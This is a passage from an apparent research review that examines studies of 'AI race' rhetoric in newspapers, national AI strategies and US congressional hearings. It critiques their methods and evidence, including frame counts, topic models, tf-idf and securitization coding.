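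The evidence about general readers is limited because the outlets that most people would think of as general news supplied less than a fifth of the competition frame's uses. About 30% (509 of 1,702) came from the three press release services, and another 17% came from four sites that write for investors. The table groups most of the leading sources in *Contending Frames* by readership. Its last column gives competition as a percentage of all uses of the four frames.

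| Sources | Competition | Gold rush | World without work | Killer robots | Competition, % of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire, PRWeb, Business Wire | 509 | 301 | 78 | 36 | 55% |
| Forbes | 230 | 96 | 81 | 43 | 51% |
| Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha, Investor's Business Daily | 293 | 195 | 148 | 20 | 45% |
| The New York Times, CNN, CNN International, U.S. News, Fox News, The Boston Globe, The Christian Science Monitor, Slate | 327 | 48 | 251 | 247 | 37% |

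The competition frame was most dominant in press releases and least dominant in general news, where most outlets used another frame more often. "Killer robots" was more common than competition in The New York Times, The Christian Science Monitor and Slate, as was "world without work" at Fox News and CNN International. Competition led only at CNN, U.S. News and The Boston Globe.

Companies write press releases to promote themselves, so many of these 509 uses probably concern rival products, the search for talent or actual contests for programmers. Companies also account for about 56% of the mentions of organizations in articles with the competition frame, compared with 17% for the US government and 1.4% for foreign governments. The figure for foreign governments may be low partly because journalists tend to write "China", which is not an organization. Although these articles mentioned Trump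 more than any other person, the organization they mentioned most was Google, and Imbrie and colleagues point out that the frame describes business competition as well as geopolitics.

The strongest support for convergence is that the competition frame grew relative to the other three, from 47% of all uses of the four frames before 2020 to 50% in 2020. Most of that gain came from a sharp drop in use of the killer robots frame, and the share of AI articles using the competition frame was falling at the same time.

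None of this rules out convergence at newspapers, because a changing mix of sources could hide it. Suppose 3% of newspaper articles about AI and 1% of press releases use race language, and neither rate ever changes. If press releases grew from 20% of the corpus to 60%, the overall share would fall from 2.6% to 1.8%. A flat overall share could therefore conceal an increase at newspapers. Testing for this would require the frame's share at each outlet in each year, but *Contending Frames* gives outlet totals only for the nine years together. The claim might be right, but the published figures don't establish it, and there is even less evidence that specialists passed the frame on to the public.

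### Comparing newspapers

*A ‘New Arms Race’* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compares the Washington Post, which is missing from the LexisNexis corpus, with the South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's English-language daily. It examines how newspapers in two different "discourse cultures" portray the contest between China and the United States for leadership in AI. Nguyen and Hekman analyzed 3,055 texts, partly by hand and partly with a dictionary combined with named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people, places and organizations. This combination lets a researcher compare the words a newspaper uses in connection with each country.

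The two newspapers described AI's potential in similar ways but differed on risks and conflicts. The Washington Post seemed more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. Global influence is part of what people mean by winning the AI race, so the South China Morning Post's more optimistic coverage was not necessarily less competitive. A dictionary limited to terms for conflict and threat would miss this optimistic race language.

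Nguyen and Hekman attribute the contrast to cultural differences. They may be right, but comparing one newspaper from each country can't separate the effect of the country from that of the newspaper. Outlets within the same country, and even within the same company, differ considerably. In the data from Imbrie and colleagues, the competition frame accounted for 48% of uses of the four frames at CNN and 22% at CNN International. If a researcher had picked one of the two to represent American journalism, the result would have depended heavily on which one.

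The Wall Street Journal is also missing from LexisNexis, but researchers have analyzed 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology that it and The New York Times published between 2016 and 2023. They found that "techno-nationalism", roughly the view of technology as an instrument of national power, became more common. This fits the impression that American coverage of China hardened. But the reports are all about China, and AI is only one of the technologies they cover, so they can show how the two newspapers wrote about a rival but not how much of the coverage of AI was about rivalry.

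Most newspaper research on AI concerns American and British outlets. Farías Mota (2026), in *Weapon, wonder or both*, studied 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve major newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. She found that the two groups told fundamentally different stories about AI, but that the rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main themes of the coverage, often described in terms of a technological race, strategic competition and national security.

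She also identified two moments when AI became more political. The first was the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of algorithms to influence elections. The second was the release of ChatGPT, after which coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in two years. Neither had much to do with China. If political coverage grew mainly because of disinformation, elections and regulation, as she argues, the rivalry could have become more visible without taking up a larger share of that coverage.

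Her main tool was topic modeling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and the researcher decides what each group is about. This method works well for finding important subjects, but it doesn't measure the share of articles that present a subject as a race. An article about chip exports, for example, doesn't necessarily use race language.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to go beyond topics by asking what lesson each article teaches. They searched for AI in English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The search returned 48,201 articles, but many only mentioned AI or were about something else, such as Air India. A language model listed three central topics for each article, and the researchers kept the 8,924 articles that had AI as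 one of the three. They added 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison. Two language models then wrote a one-sentence moral for every article and reduced it to two or three keywords.

North American articles about AI had more morals about skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than articles from the other regions, and fewer about development, prosperity, progress and competitiveness. This doesn't necessarily mean that North American newspapers use less race language. Competitiveness is listed beside progress and prosperity, so it probably often means that a company or country should become good at something. An article warning that the United States is falling behind might get the keyword "risk" instead. Cooperation and collaboration were also less common morals in North America, so they didn't replace competitiveness.

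Much of the negativity in North American coverage of AI reflected the tone of North American news in general. North American articles about AI had a 33% predicted probability of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions, but the figure for North American articles on other subjects was 41%. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. They mention one earlier comparison on a similar scale, by Ittefaq and colleagues, which covered twelve countries and also found North American news more negative about AI. Researchers comparing threatening race language across countries would have to make the same adjustment, because American newspapers could otherwise appear unusually alarmed about China when their coverage is more negative in general.

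Piper and Pearman were fairly careful with their language models. They randomly assigned eight versions of the prompt and had people rate the keywords for 100 articles. The keywords were at least moderately relevant for 96% of articles with one model and 82% with the other. However, the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. A broad contrast between caution and innovation can hold despite this disagreement, but a finding about a single keyword, such as competitiveness, is less secure.

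### After ChatGPT and DeepSeek

McInerney wrote in 2024 that the rhetoric of an AI arms race had become increasingly prominent over the previous five years. The available counts can't confirm this widespread impression, because the figures in *Contending Frames* stop in 2020 and it is hard to find a count of race language in newspapers for any later year. The gap includes the chip export controls, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan, a period when the debate seems to have been most intense.

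Researchers have had plenty of newspaper articles to work with but have mostly used them to answer other questions. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. Even if the share of articles with race language had stayed at 1.4%, their number would have risen from about two a month to about twelve. Readers of these sites would have had good reason to feel that talk of a race was everywhere, even with no change in how journalists tended to write about AI.

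Ryazanov and colleagues studied danger and humanlike descriptions of AI. Their software matched sentences to standard situations, such as someone giving a warning. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 38% to 45%. Two people read samples of the danger-related sentences and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from afterwards. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other misuse, or about broad, unspecified threats.

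Some of their results suggest that race language might have increased too. References to executives, lawmakers and other leaders became more common, as did quotations and other reported statements. Imbrie and colleagues found that politicians and technology executives were the people who appeared most often in articles with one of their four frames. If newspapers quote such people more, they will probably print more race language, even if their journalists are skeptical of it.

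But a lot of the race language from this period could be about companies rather than countries. One sentence in the corpus describes Google's chief executive declaring a "code red" because ChatGPT threatened the company's search business.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) uses a much larger corpus of 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to the middle of 2024. It applies a form of topic modeling that finds groups of words with related meanings. The researchers labeled one of the resulting topics "China Rising". The words closest to this topic are "uschina", "slowdown", "geopolitical", "rising" and "tightening". "Slowdown" and "tightening" are common in reports about the economy and financial markets, so the topic may have as much to do with trade and interest rates as with AI. Its frequency may therefore be a poor measure of AI race language.

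Two other collections cover the period of DeepSeek's release in January 2025. For the European Union report *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) gathered 293,729 articles published by mainstream media around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. They list global competition and collaboration among the five main themes and name DeepSeek as a newcomer that prompted a reassessment of the field. They also treat the competition as background to their own work, writing in the introduction that countries "globally compete for dominance in AI innovation".

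Economics and policy were the most common frames in mainstream media articles. Security and defense was more prominent in the 4,813 articles from sources that fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had linked to disinformation. Articles that use race language would be spread across these frames. An article saying that Europe must win the AI race to stay prosperous could go under economics, one about a Chinese military program under security, and one calling for subsidies under policy.

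The report's figures on volume are useful for measuring the effect of DeepSeek. Mainstream coverage of generative AI stayed below 1,000 articles a month in 2022, was twelve times higher by June 2023, and had nearly halved by March 2025. Growth in AI coverage made race language look as if it were surging in 2020, and the later decline could have hidden a real increase in 2025. If race language doubled from 2% to 4% of articles while coverage fell from 12,000 articles a month to 6,000, a simple count would show 240 race articles a month both before and after.

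*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, covers 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that also includes the months around DeepSeek. It analyzes framing along two dimensions, time and how positive or negative a headline is. "US pulls ahead of China in AI" might be a positive headline and "China catches up with US in AI" a negative one, though both describe a race. Tone is therefore a poor substitute for a count of race language, and could be misleading if one side's newspapers present an event as good news and the other's present it as bad.

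Extending the existing count would not be very difficult. Imbrie and colleagues published their search patterns and code, so another team could run them on articles from 2021 onward. The team would probably need to add patterns for the talk of winning and dominance that became common later, and would have to rerun the expanded search on the articles from 2012 to 2020 to keep the series comparable. They would also want separate figures for press releases and newspapers, and for countries and companies, because the 2020 total combines them.

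## Race narratives in national AI strategies

In a national AI strategy, a government sets out its goals for AI and what it plans to fund, build or regulate to reach them. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) covers 74 national strategies and three regional ones. Race language is easier to study in these documents than in newspapers because there are few enough to read in full, and each government endorses the wording, so researchers don't have to work out whether a journalist is only quoting someone. But governments write strategies to persuade, so it is hard to know how far they believe what they publish.

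### From 81 documents to three stories

Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, reconstructed the stories that the United States, China and the European Union (EU) tell about AI. They used 81 strategies, white papers and policy reports from 2016 to mid-2023. They had first tried out the method on 15 Chinese documents in a pilot paper, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann's *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (2023), where they explain how they get from a document to a story. Their codebook has three parts:

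- Setting: whether the world appears confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether AI appears mainly as an opportunity or a danger, and as a matter for the economy and society or for security.
- Characters: what motives and behavior the government ascribes to the other two powers.
- Plot: what the government wants to achieve with AI, for what larger purpose, and through which measures at home and abroad.

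To settle the categories, all three researchers read the same three documents, one from each power, compared their results and revised the codebook. They repeated this with three documents before coding the whole collection. They then reassembled the coded passages into stories and used expert interviews to check their findings and fill gaps. The pilot paper reports no kappa or similar measure of agreement between coders, so readers can't tell how often the three disagreed.

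The method takes a lot of interpretation. China's State Council wrote in its 2017 plan that the "major developed countries" were pursuing AI "to enhance national competitiveness and protect national security". Lambach and colleagues read this link between AI and national security as a confrontational setting. They took the characters called "major developed countries" to include the United States and the EU, whose motive is to seize the initiative in a new round of competition. They drew the plot from the plan's targets, which end with China as the world's primary center of AI innovation in 2030.

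Another reader could disagree about the setting, since many governments connect AI with national security without seeking confrontation. The researchers' inference about who is meant matters more, because the Chinese documents almost never name the United States or the EU. When the foreign ministry wrote in 2021 that countries should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", the researchers took this to be about the United States. They are probably right, but a search for the country's name would have missed the passage. The researchers also worked mostly from English translations, so their results depend partly on how translators rendered Chinese terms for competition.

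In the full set of documents, each power assigns a role to itself and to each of the other two. The table shows Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues' summary of these roles.

| Story told by | Role of the United States | Role of China | Role of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A leader under challenge | Main strategic competitor and a threat to the international order | Like-minded, but difficult because of its regulation |
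| China | The leader to catch and overtake, seldom named | An AI superpower by 2030 | Marginal: a regulator and a possible market |
| EU | Both competitor and partner | A systemic rival, with some cooperation | One AI leader among several |

The American government wants to stay ahead and the Chinese government wants to overtake it, so they can't both succeed. This is presumably why Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues conclude that their results "reinforce expectations of an intensifying 'AI race'" between the two countries. The EU's narrative allows for several leaders and presents trustworthy AI as a European trademark. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues see the EU "more as a bystander", although it wants to lead on international norms and standards.

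The expectation that the race will intensify seems to be based on how the stories fit together, not on a yearly count of race language. In the pilot paper, the same researchers had the impression that official talk about AI had become slightly more down-to-earth, even as US-China relations worsened. The 81 documents also stop in mid-2023, only months after ChatGPT was released.

Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues see the greatest risk of confrontation in competition over hardware, data and computing power. Competition for skilled people is among the most important areas of rivalry in the documents, but it is less likely to turn hostile. The three powers depend on one another in research. The researchers also doubt that material interests fully explain the contest, because being recognised as an AI leader brings status, much as leadership in earlier prestige technologies did.

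### Arms race or innovation race?

Lambach also co-wrote a 2025 study, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, that seems to point the other way. His three co-authors, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, summarize it in German in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the AI arms race"). They argue that the term "AI arms race" is misleading and that people should avoid it. They prefer "geopolitical innovation race", meaning that networks of companies, states and research institutions compete for technological supremacy while also working together.

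The team analyzed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They drew on research about innovation, geopolitics and international relations to identify four ways an innovation race should differ from an arms race: in its payoffs, actors, motives and technology. They then examined how each appeared in the papers.

In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. The three governments sometimes treat talent, patents and early investment this way, but they also describe gains that everyone can share, for example through common standards. States in an arms race also act as single units, whereas these governments say they steer networks. China's network links ministries, provinces and leading companies, and American officials write of an "ecosystem" that free-market capitalism strengthens.

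The evidence on motives is also mixed. An arms race is about security, but American officials present security and economic growth as intertwined, and Chinese officials combine global supremacy, economic benefits and the fusion of civilian and military research. All three powers also pursue status. Finally, an arms race needs a weapon, whereas governments mostly describe AI as a key technology for the economy and society. One Chinese document mentions "killer bees", but such images are rare.

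Mixed motives are not strong evidence against an arms race, since governments have also built battleships and missiles partly for prestige and jobs. The point about weapons is stronger, but it depends on the choice of documents. A ministry of education won't write much about weapons, and of all its AI plans, a government is least likely to publish the military ones. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues are careful to limit their claim to publicly accessible documents when they say that China puts economic and social change ahead of military uses.

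The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues use "AI race" to mean a contest for leadership, which Schmid and colleagues accept, and the pilot paper also calls "AI arms race" a misnomer. The studies differ in the question they address. Reconstructing a plot involves looking for what each government wants, and the American and Chinese governments want incompatible things. Trade, standards and joint research stand out when a researcher tests whether "arms race" is the right concept, because they don't fit it.

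The two teams drew on some of the same documents, including a 2019 Chinese white paper on AI security standards. Lambach and colleagues cite it for the statement that all major countries treat AI as a national development strategy, and for China's interest in cooperating on governance. Schmid and colleagues cite it for its mention of killer bees. PEASEC, Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt, writes in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, an English notice about the 2025 study, that opportunities for transnational cooperation exist "but are rarely used", a summary that fits both studies.

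Schmid and colleagues also warn that the race metaphor helps turn innovation into geopolitics. Their own term keeps the word "race", so it may do less to prevent this than they hope.

### What word counts add

*Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) aims to compare policy documents more objectively. It covers 16 American documents from the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, four Chinese national documents and 28 Chinese local ones. Hine and Floridi combined close reading with several language-processing tools, none of which directly measures language about an AI race.

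One of them, tf-idf, finds the words that are distinctive of a document. In its standard form, a word's score is

tf-idf = (frequency of the word in the document) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in a reference collection and n is the number of those that contain the word. "The" occurs in all of them, so N / n is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the word scores zero. Hine and Floridi listed the 20 highest-scoring words in each document. Words about competition did not stand out overall, although the two researchers conclude that competition with China underlies the American emphasis on American technology. The two findings are compatible. If every strategy in the reference collection mentioned competition, tf-idf would push that word down for the same reason as "the", so the method is poorly suited to finding language that all governments share.

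Hine and Floridi also found the Chinese documents more consistent in focus. Seven words appeared in at least 75% of them, and no word was that common in the American ones. If the Chinese figure covers only the four national documents, a word had to appear on the word lists for just three of them to reach 75%, compared with 12 of 16 for the American documents. A word with an even chance of appearing on each list would reach that threshold 31% of the time in the Chinese documents and 4% of the time in the American ones. Some of the apparent consistency may therefore come from the small number of Chinese documents.

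Counting country names was more revealing. "China" occurs 205 times (0.081% of all words) in the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It occurs three times (0.013%) in an Obama-era report on automation and the economy, in a discussion of how well Chinese students do at math. Of the four Chinese national documents, only a white paper on technical standards mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside the EU or Japan or in connection with an American standards institute.

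Those eight mentions are 0.025% of the white paper's words, almost twice the rate at which the Obama report mentions China. The higher rate does not show that the white paper is more hostile, because a government can name another country without describing it as a rival. A government can also describe a rivalry without naming anyone, as the white paper seems to do. In what appears to be the same white paper, Lambach and colleagues found the aim that China's AI industry should "seize the lead and gain the advantage in global competition".

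Hine and Floridi also used Google software to rate the texts' emotional tone. The software rated the Chinese documents as largely positive and the American ones as more balanced and more emotional. Tone is a poor indicator of race language in these texts, as it is in newspaper headlines.

### Competition as a reason to hurry

Governments outside the United States and China also use race language. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 documents from the United States, China, France and Germany. They focused more on the argument that held each text together than on the policies, and found much the same argument in all four countries.

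In national AI strategies, governments argue roughly that AI is a historic break that is coming whatever anyone does, that other countries are already competing over it, and that national prosperity and security depend on keeping up. Since nobody knows exactly how things will turn out, they say, the country needs leadership, which the government offers to provide. The appeal to competition presents something that will happen anyway as something the country must pursue. The German government, for example, warned in its High-Tech Strategy that "the fast beat the slow" and that the winners would be those who open up new markets early. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the argument is not quite consistent, because leaders would have little left to decide if AI were an unstoppable force.

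The four governments described very different futures. Germany emphasized manufacturing and ethics, and France presented AI as a way to serve humanity in medicine and the environment. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers through a free market, and China's government wanted AI to help maintain social stability, partly by monitoring what groups of people think and do. A country's belief that it must compete therefore doesn't determine what it will do with AI.

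The German warning also does not quite fit the picture of the EU as a near bystander. This may be because a national government writing for its own industry has more reason to issue such a warning than the European Commission, which needs the agreement of many governments and is proud of its rules.

Ulnicane's three-page commentary *Against the new space race* (2022) criticizes the race narrative, in which superpowers compete, one country wins major benefits and the others fall behind. She argues that this narrative presents technological development as a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and favors high technology over social problems. In her view, all three problems reflect narrow, short-term economic interests taking priority over society's long-term needs.

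National AI strategies partly support the claim that race rhetoric creates pressure against regulation and treats AI as a zero-sum game. Hine and Floridi found that documents from the first Trump administration present excessive rules as a threat to innovation and American competitiveness. But the EU also talks about competition and treats its rules as a selling point. Schmid and colleagues found governments wavering between relative advantage and shared gains. China's 2017 plan combines the goal of leading the world with hopes that AI will help with an aging population and environmental limits. The plan doesn't refute the zero-sum claim, though, because listing social problems doesn't show that the government spent money on them.

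Others reject the arms race as a model for AI but favor the space race. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, recommends the space race as an example of a rivalry that diplomacy turned into a system of shared rules. Ulnicane wants much the same thing from governments but draws the opposite lesson from the space race.

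### How the official wording changed

American officials have written about AI leadership under every president since 2016, but in different terms. The older American quotations in this table come from Hine and Floridi and from Bareis and Katzenbach.

| Year | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | White House report under Obama | AI "by and for diverse populations" |
| 2018 | White House summit on AI under Trump | "America has been the global leader in AI" |
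| 2018 | Defense Department AI strategy | "our adversaries and competitors are aggressively working to define the future" |
| 2021 | NSCAI final report | "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States" |
| 2025 | AI Action Plan under Trump | "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | EU AI Continent Action Plan | "committed and determined to become a global leader" |

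In these passages, the American wording changes from leadership to leadership under threat, and then to dominance. A country can share leadership or hold it in only some areas, which is harder to imagine with dominance. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump rules that out by calling for dominance that is "unquestioned and unchallenged".

According to the plan's introduction, as quoted in Asia Times, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The next sentence compares this to winning the space race. On its website, the White House adds that victory will bring "a new era of human flourishing". None of these passages mentions China, although *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as aiming for supremacy in a race with China. OpenAI had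 been more explicit about the rival in its submission to the government that March.

Differences in wording between US AI policy documents may reflect the type of document as well as a change of president. A defense ministry, for example, will write about adversaries under any president. The NSCAI dates from 2018 and worked under both Trump and Biden, yet Hine and Floridi treat its report as one of the two main developments in Biden's early AI policy. The other was a relaunched White House website that emphasized ethics, fairness and privacy. A researcher who relied only on the website would describe a much gentler administration than the report suggests.

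Hine and Floridi compared a research plan from the Obama administration with two Trump-era documents based on it, testing which words had become more common. "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" had increased in both. The test treats every word as an independent draw, but writers tend to repeat themselves, so the increases are probably less certain than the results suggest. Hine and Floridi describe such terms as bombastic, though "partnerships" may refer to the government working with companies. They also found more about diversity in the 2019 update to the plan than in the original, so the growing emphasis on American leadership did not displace all of the earlier priorities.

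The EU's wording is more modest in one respect. The opening sentence of the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) promises "a" global leader, which leaves room for others, and Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found the same wording in the older documents. But the plan's announcement, reproduced by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) as *Commission sets course for Europe's AI leadership* (2025), includes the sentence "The race for leadership in AI is far from over." The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said much the same in Paris that February, adding that global leadership was "still up for grabs", as ECFR's *Back to the future* recounts. For the EU, the phrase is a way to encourage Europeans to invest, which would have little point if the race were over. It also makes the EU sound less like a bystander than it did in the documents up to 2023.

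China published a plan for global AI governance within days of the American one. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* contrasts the Chinese plan's calls for cooperation, a role for the United Nations and fair access to AI with the American emphasis on supremacy. She thinks both governments were less concerned with immediate policy than with who gets to set the rules, and she describes the two releases as part of "a new kind of arms race". She may be right, but this is her interpretation of China's motives, since the plan's text is about cooperation.

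### What strategies are evidence of

The same government can sound quite different depending on its readers. In 2018, Chinese standards officials wrote about seizing the lead. Three years later, in position papers on military AI and AI ethics, the foreign ministry asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage and opposed "exclusive groups". Neither position is obviously insincere, since China could want an industrial lead and also worry about American military AI.

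Some readers of AI strategies are government officials. Hine and Floridi compared local Chinese plans with a national action plan from 2017 and found 418 substantial matches. Many were stock phrases, but Shenzhen and Nansha had copied a whole section on healthcare research. They suspect that some local officials were complying as a formality to show loyalty to the Communist Party. If 28 local governments copy a sentence about global leadership from Beijing, that is evidence of only one opinion.

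Governments can also use the same word to mean different things. In December 2020 Trump signed an executive order on "trustworthy" AI, but Hine and Floridi found that the word occurs only in the title. The text is about winning public trust so that agencies can use more AI, whereas the EU's expert guidelines use "trustworthy" for AI that respects human rights. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* finds a similar gap more generally between the values governments profess and the commitments needed to put them into practice. Talk of winning a race could likewise have little connection to budgets and laws.

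*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that policy texts are better evidence of intentions than of implementation or social effects. That seems right, though a strategy contains only the intentions a government was willing to publish.

*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) argues that the different narratives of the United States, China and the EU produce conflicting policies and so hinder international coordination. Bareis and Katzenbach think that governments help bring about a future by spending heavily on it. Both claims are plausible, but comparing texts and policies can't establish them, since a government that already wanted export controls may have used a story about a dangerous rival to justify them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which maps how official texts from 2023 to 2025 connect concepts such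 as safety with other ideas, instead attributes the differences between the three powers to their institutions.

Internal documents can help show whether officials believe the race rhetoric they use in public. In 2018 the defense secretary, Jim Mattis, wrote to Trump urging him to create a national AI strategy. According to press reports that Hine and Floridi cite, he argued that the United States was not keeping pace with the plans of China and other countries. Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, though Hine and Floridi do not claim that the memo caused it. Mattis was also trying to persuade, but he was writing to the president rather than the public, so the memo is some evidence that the fear of falling behind was not just a story meant for outsiders.

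## Race language in American speeches and hearings

Speeches, testimony and hearings show more of the disagreement among politicians and agencies than a national strategy does, because a strategy contains the wording that a government could agree on. They also show what each speaker wants to justify by invoking the race. Researchers have read these texts closely but have done very little quantitative analysis of them.

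### How a securitization study works

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to 25 "speech acts" about AI in the United States. Most are written documents, including executive orders, official reports, scientists' statements and news articles.

The analysis identifies a speaker, something the speaker wants to protect, a threat to its survival, an audience, and an exceptional measure that the threat is meant to justify. The threat doesn't have to be real, as long as the audience finds it persuasive.

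The NSCAI's 2019 interim report shows how the steps apply. The commission is the speaker, and its audience is the president and Congress, whom it advises. It wants to protect American national security and presents China as the threat. The measures are mainly military. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codes that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assigned to passages in the report, compared with 1.60% for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

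The evidence is weakest on exceptional measures and audience acceptance. A passage about the military is not necessarily a request for anything exceptional. In 2021, for instance, the commission asked for more Pentagon spending and tighter export controls, both of which Congress and the administration could provide through ordinary procedures. The study also doesn't examine whether the president or Congress accepted the commission's claim, so it can show an attempt at securitization but not a successful one.

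*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment that presented AI to state legislators in different ways and found stories as persuasive as expert information. A similar experiment could test how an audience reacts to race language by presenting the same bill with and without a warning about China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the interim report. That is surprisingly many, since Hine and Floridi found only 205 in the commission's final report of 2021, which was about 250,000 words long. The two teams may have counted differently, or the higher figure may come from another document.

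### Threats, risks and the choice of texts

The study distinguishes two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based language names an adversary, stresses urgency and defends exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes possible future harms, often without naming an adversary, and favors precautions and rules. Race language is mostly threat-based. Biden's order is the main example of risk-based language. "Regulation" makes up 20.32% of its codes, compared with 3.34% in the NSCAI report.

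Scientists' statements usually present all of humanity as in danger. An exception among experts is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify two main drivers of threat-based language: the perception of geopolitical rivalry, including the idea of an arms race, and the tendency of defense institutions to put national security first. They argue that regulatory agencies and existing rules encourage risk-based language. This is plausible, but comparing the NSCAI report with Biden's order can't establish it, because the two texts come from different presidencies as well as different kinds of institution, and only the order came after ChatGPT's release.

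The researchers consider whether the president's party also matters, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They rightly call the evidence inconclusive. Two of the clearest threat-based texts from the Trump years are by the NSCAI and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides research to members of Congress. Neither spoke for Trump's White House, and his own 2020 order on trustworthy AI was closer to risk-based language.

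The CRS report also shows a problem with the codes. "Militarization" accounts for 43.7% of the codes assigned to it, about four times the NSCAI's figure, but this probably reflects the report's subject more than any attempt to justify exceptional measures. The report is called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, and the CRS doesn't recommend policies.

The choice of texts limits what the study can show about how common such language is. To find government documents, the researchers searched departments' websites for texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They chose scientific organizations and experts for their influence, and CNN and The New York Times for their reach. They included texts with nuanced or contradictory views, which made them less likely to pick only the most alarming ones, but a text that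 never mentioned security or risk was unlikely to be selected.

Only two of the 25 texts in the study treated AI as ordinary politics, but the way the texts were selected makes this weak evidence about how American officials usually discuss it. If a department publishes 200 texts about AI and 20 of them discuss security threats, a search for threats finds only those 20. The researcher may then conclude that the department treats AI as a security issue, although 90% of its texts don't. The selection does less harm to comparisons between different kinds of security language, which are the study's main subject.

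Even in this sample, rivalry was not especially prominent. The researchers used the code "adversary" 255 times, compared with 1,367 for "security" and 1,135 for "risk". "Race" is not among the nine most frequent codes they list.

The policy consequences they describe are mostly inferences. They expect threat-based language to encourage governments to militarize AI and take less care, and to make agreements harder to reach. In an extreme case, a country might attack a rival's data centers to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. But rivalry could also produce policies that help everyone. If the US government made AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft, criminals and terrorists would find it harder to steal them too.

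Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that how a speaker frames the threat, and which measure follows, matter more than whether the speaker wants to protect one country or all of humanity. They prefer risk management through ordinary politics, and point out that a requirement to report large training runs can be justified without an emergency, since the aviation and pharmaceutical industries have similar rules. Their arguments are reasonable, but the study doesn't compare what governments did after hearing threat-based and risk-based language.

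### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced about 15 hours of testimony on subjects such as journalism, election deepfakes and rules for AI, but none was specifically about China.

She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and says ten of the sixteen represented it, but her own list contains 21 witnesses. She classifies eight as industry only, three as both industry and research, and two as formerly industry. The industry's share is between 38% and 62%, depending on which of these groups are counted. The other witnesses came from universities, news organizations and a state government.

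Leach coded passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American AI companies advance the country's values and interests, which she calls "AI nationalism".

In her account, witnesses introduce these assumptions and senators then adopt them, often without the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

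The order of the hearings doesn't always support this account. Leach quotes Nvidia executive William Dally saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, then notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. She also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up industry's link between AI and American values, but he spoke at the first hearing, before the industry remarks she quotes about China and the American lead. Senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, or they may already have held them.

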